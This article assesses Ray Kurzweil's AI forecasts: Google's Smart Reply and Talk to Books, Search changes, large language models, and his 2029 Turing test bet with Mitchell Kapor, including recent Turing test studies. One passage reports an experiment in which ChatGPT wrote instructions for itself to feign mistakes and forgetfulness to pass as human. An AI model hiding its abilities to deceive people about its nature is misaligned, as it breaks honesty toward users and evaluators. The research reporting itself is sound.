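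Kurzweil said Watson missed the conclusion that Mary owns the Volvo John sold her. Neither Smart Reply nor Talk to Books had a separate step for drawing such conclusions. Talk to Books could have found a sentence about Mary's car if a book contained one, but it couldn't have written that sentence itself. The embeddings may still have captured some simple inferences, because Cer and colleagues trained their encoder partly on pairs of sentences labelled by whether one followed from the other. The systems were good at recognising that two pieces of text belonged together, but this falls well short of the understanding Kurzweil said Watson lacked.

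### Which of his aims did they meet?

Of his aims, Kurzweil most clearly met the modest early one of improving Google's applications. Smart Reply did this for Gmail on a very large scale. He had also mentioned search and question answering, and Talk to Books was a working example of search by meaning. But Talk to Books was a separate experiment, and Google's closing statement doesn't name its main search engine among the products that benefited.

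Smart Reply also achieved a small part of Kurzweil's plan for computers that would help people before they asked, because it suggested replies without a request. He had wanted such a system to learn each user's concerns too, but the ranking method Henderson and colleagues described had no embedding for the individual user. The team's earlier Reddit program did have one.

Talk to Books came closest to Kurzweil's most ambitious aim, a computer that would read everything and discuss it. It covered 100,000 books but handled each sentence separately, so it couldn't follow an argument or a plot from one page to the next. It couldn't follow a discussion either, because it treated everything the user typed as the first line of a new conversation.

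## How do the promises and the 2029 forecast look after large language models?

Other teams built the programs that could follow a discussion. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer working on YouTube, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project at Google. Google revealed Meena in a 2020 paper and reported that it had learned from 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed that LaMDA could take on a personality by presenting two recorded conversations, one in which it answered questions as Pluto and one as a paper airplane. The public could not use LaMDA at the time.

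De Freitas and Shazeer had been trying to get the chatbot into Google Assistant since 2020, according to Fox Business. They left Google in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Its software, released in 2022, let people create chatbots that played roles such as Socrates or a psychologist. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google followed with Bard in March 2023.

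Character.AI was the first of these products to offer a chatbot with a personality of the user's choice, as Kurzweil had described in 2016. ChatGPT users could also paste in some of their own writing and ask for replies in the same style. At first ChatGPT could take in only a few pages at a time, so this was a rough version of a chatbot made from a whole blog. The only deadline Kurzweil gave was the end of 2016. Character.AI came five to six years after that, and ChatGPT five years and 11 months after. Both relied on transformers, which Google researchers didn't introduce until 2017, so nobody yet knew how to build such a chatbot well when Kurzweil promised one in May 2016.

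### Did Google Search change as he predicted?

Google Search changed more slowly than Kurzweil predicted in 2012, but roughly on the schedule he gave in 2014.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering that really works, and answers before the question | 2015–2017 | Search answered many simple factual questions but didn't listen to conversations and offer help | Mostly missed |
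| Noticeably more human-like search | 2019–2022 | Google began using a language model to interpret searches in 2019 | Met, on a generous reading |
| A search engine that reads everything and discusses it | No date | Google put AI-written answers above its links in 2024 | Partly achieved |
| Human-like search | 2029 | | Still open |

Kurzweil's own remarks in 2022 are evidence that the first forecast failed. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it would be useful to have a system that listened to your conversation and supplied the name of an actress you couldn't remember, and that this could "just about be done today". Ten years earlier, he had expected such systems by 2017 at the latest.

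The second forecast did better because of BERT, a transformer that other Google researchers had developed. In October 2019, Google announced that BERT was helping Search interpret about one in ten English-language queries in the United States. It could use small words like "to" and "for", which often change what a query means. This was a real advance in understanding, and it came in the first year of Kurzweil's five-to-eight-year window. But most users would have seen only better links, not a search engine that replied to a paragraph-long question with follow-up questions.

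The conversational version arrived a little late. Google had been demonstrating search products with generated answers internally since early 2022. After ChatGPT came out, the company declared a "code red" and asked its founders for help, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. Even then, it launched Bard as a separate product. AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of the results page, reached all US users in May 2024.

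Part of the delay came from Google's business concerns. The company earned most of its revenue from search advertising. Its executives worried about its reputation, and tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. The executives also worried that publishers would object if a program summarised their pages and readers stopped visiting them. Kurzweil's forecasts covered what the technology could do, but not why a company might choose not to use it.

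### Did large language models vindicate his method?

In November 2016, Kurzweil called learning from less data the big challenge in AI, partly because Google's text had no labels for its meaning. Worth quotes him as adding, "we don't even know how we would annotate it". He said the model in *How to Create a Mind* could learn from fewer examples than neural networks could.

Large language models succeeded with a different method, which needs no annotation because the text already contains the right answers. Given "John sold his red", a program predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the actual word, "Volvo", and adjusts itself to make that word more likely next time. If the text continues "to Mary, so the car now belongs to", predicting "Mary" takes something like the inference that Kurzweil said Watson couldn't make, but nobody has to label the sentence with the fact that she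 owns the car.

These models also learned from far more text than a person could. A person hearing 20,000 words a day would need about 5,500 years to hear the 40 billion words Meena learned from, and later models used much more. Kurzweil was partly right about learning from less data, since a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's message. But it can do this only because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text.

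By 2022, Kurzweil himself was emphasising scale. He told Fridman that language models with about 10 billion parameters (the numbers a program adjusts as it learns) "didn't work very well", while those with 100 billion worked fairly well.

Kurzweil's fullest explanation is in *The Singularity is Nearer*, where he describes a visit he made as a teenager to Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network called the Perceptron. It had one layer and could recognise printed letters, but it struggled when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought adding layers would solve the problem, but he died in 1971 without testing this. A 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that one-layer networks couldn't solve certain problems, and most of the funding disappeared.

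Kurzweil writes that cheaper hardware eventually made networks with many layers practical. By his estimate, the amount of computing an inflation-adjusted dollar could buy grew about 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. This supports what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance helps engineers design the next.

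In 2016 he had explained the same breakthrough differently, saying that networks had been stuck at three or four layers because of "a math problem", which Geoffrey Hinton and others had solved. The two explanations are compatible, because researchers needed both better methods and faster machines. But only the hardware explanation follows from his law, and nobody in 1999 could have predicted from the falling price of computing which methods would work.

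The success of large language models supports Kurzweil's general expectations better than his design. He was right that computers would learn language by reading vast amounts of text, and that cheap computing would make this possible. But the successful programs were neural networks rather than the hidden Markov models he had favoured, and they needed more data, when he was looking for ways to use less.

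### The 2029 forecast and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil says he gave a range of dates around 2029 in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). He settled on 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected computers to pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

Kurzweil says most experts thought his 2029 forecast was far too early. He often mentions a Stanford conference that polled AI researchers about it, but his accounts of the poll vary. In 2016 he said the consensus had been hundreds of years, with 25% answering "never", but in 2022 he said the average had been 100 years, with 20% answering "never". He also says experts at a 2006 Dartmouth conference expected it to take 50 years.

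In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. Its rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much more detailed than anything Alan Turing wrote in 1950:

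- A committee chooses three judges and three human participants whom the judges don't know. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat on the committee or name someone to take it, and those two members choose the third.
- Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours each. With three judges, that makes 24 hours of interviews.
- The computer and the people try to seem as human as possible, and all of them may invent a life story.
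- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

The computer has to meet both of the last two conditions. Suppose the judges gave these rankings:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
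| Computer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Person A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Person B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Person C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The computer beats persons B and C, so it meets the ranking condition. It would still fail the test if two judges had marked it as a machine. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would sometimes fail the ranking condition by chance, though in fewer than half of cases.

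Kurzweil has called these rules much harder than other versions of the test. He told Fridman that a valid test should last for hours and have a judge who knows what computers can and can't do. The rules require a test that long but let the committee choose the judges.

In 2014, when people were saying that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil posted a transcript of his own conversation with it and found it lacking. He said he expected a long period of dubious claims. His strictness counts in his favour, because he would have won his bet with Kapor if Kapor had accepted such a claim.

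### Have language models passed a Turing test?

Language models have passed several Turing tests, all easier than Kapor's. The best known are by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who first reported their results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A version appeared in a journal in 2026, and Dolan (2026) covered it in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

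In the main experiments, 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform served as judges or as the people the judges questioned. A judge chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then decided which was the person. If judges guessed at random, they would pick the program 50% of the time.

The result depended heavily on the program's instructions. When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. When they told it only that it was taking part in a Turing test, the figure fell to 36%. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 fell from 56% to 38% with the same change. The judges weren't just guessing, since they chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time.

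A fair objection to treating the result as a measure of the model's own intelligence is that the researchers did part of the program's work by writing the character. Bergen said that the models could appear human but were less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The objection wouldn't matter under Kapor's rules, which allow a computer to present a fictional history and don't require it to invent the character unaided.

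Jones and Bergen then gave 205 new participants 15 minutes per game. With the character instructions, GPT-5 scored 59% and LLaMa-3.1 scored 56%, the same as LLaMa had in the shorter games. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had in the shorter games, but the model and judges were different, so the drop can't be attributed to the longer conversations.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested both objections, about the short games and the researchers' help, in an experiment in Finland. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as human. The instructions were to make small mistakes, forget details and avoid "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly". Kurzweil had long predicted that a machine would need to hide its abilities in this way.

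Each of the 36 judges sent written questions to the model and to another person, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges identified the human, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the judges to do better than chance, partly because Finnish makes up only a small share of the text that models learn from.

In 23 rounds, judges took colloquial Finnish as evidence of a human writer, and they were right only twice. They did better when they tested for known strengths and weaknesses of language models, although the evidence for this was weaker. Experts might therefore be harder to fool, as Kurzweil has argued.

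The Finnish games were also less demanding than their length suggests. Judges asked about five questions on average, and the program had access to the length of each human answer and could match it. With only 36 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a real ability to spot the machine. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means every judge was right, the score was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.36.

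| Test | Time | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor bet | Two hours with each candidate | Three, chosen by a committee | No known attempt |
| Jones and Bergen, main experiments | Five minutes, shared between two candidates | Students and online participants | GPT-4.5 chosen as human 73% of the time |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | 15 minutes, shared between two candidates | Online participants | GPT-5 chosen as human 59% of the time |
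| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | 36 volunteers | 17 right, 16 wrong, three undecided |

In Jones and Bergen's main experiments, judges spent about two and a half minutes with each candidate if they divided their time equally. Kapor's rules allow two hours with each candidate.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, followed Turing's original instructions as closely as possible and found that only one participant mistook GPT-4 for the human. A revised version in August 2026 concluded that it was premature to say language models had passed. The result is a good reason to think that a test's design matters, but it can't show that a current model would fail, because GPT-4 is several generations old.

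### Has the forecast already come true?

Kurzweil has not changed his date. In 2022 he told Fridman that a large language model would pass the test but would have to improve first. His example was a model that could work out how many legs ten elephants have but got confused when asked about 11. Models have long been free of that weakness, and they now solve research problems in mathematics. He repeated in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2029, and he still held to roughly that date in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

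His latest known statement, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (21 November 2026), goes a little further. Speaking about putting "language and purpose" inside a machine, he said "that's already been done". But he was answering a question about merging brains with AI, and he didn't say that a computer had passed the Turing test or that he had won his bet.

The bet still appears to be open. No one appears to have held a test under its rules, and Kapor can win only once 2029 has ended. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). On a related question about a long test with well-informed judges, their median estimate for a pass was April 2029. Kurzweil said in 2022 that only a year earlier, Metaculus forecasters had expected a pass in 2042.

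People who think the forecast has already come true have a strong case if human-level language means the ability to pass for a person in ordinary conversation. Different researchers have found the same result with different models and in two languages, and ordinary judges did no better than chance even when they had plenty of time. If Kurzweil meant this in 1999, his forecast came true about four years early.

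But Kurzweil usually meant more than that. In 2016 he said that passing a valid test would take the full range of human intelligence and that "cute natural language processing tricks" wouldn't be enough. Judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments mostly made small talk, which demands much less. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model could use the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. By Kurzweil's stricter definition, the evidence is encouraging but incomplete, and a test like Kapor's would help settle the matter.

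Kurzweil set his highest standard for human-level AI in October 2024, on a podcast with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who had introduced him to Larry Page. He said it would equal or surpass any human at anything people can do. Five months later he was still predicting this for 2029, so he evidently didn't think AI had achieved it yet. Passing a Turing test wouldn't show that AI had met this standard, because a program could pass for a person in conversation and still fall short of the best people at other kinds of work.

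Even a clear pass wouldn't settle what passing means. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes people who think language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, people who think they have passed without being intelligent, and people who think they haven't passed. Kurzweil told Fridman that he would consider a machine conscious if it passed a valid test, though he called this a philosophical belief that nobody could prove. The bet depends only on the judges' verdicts and rankings.
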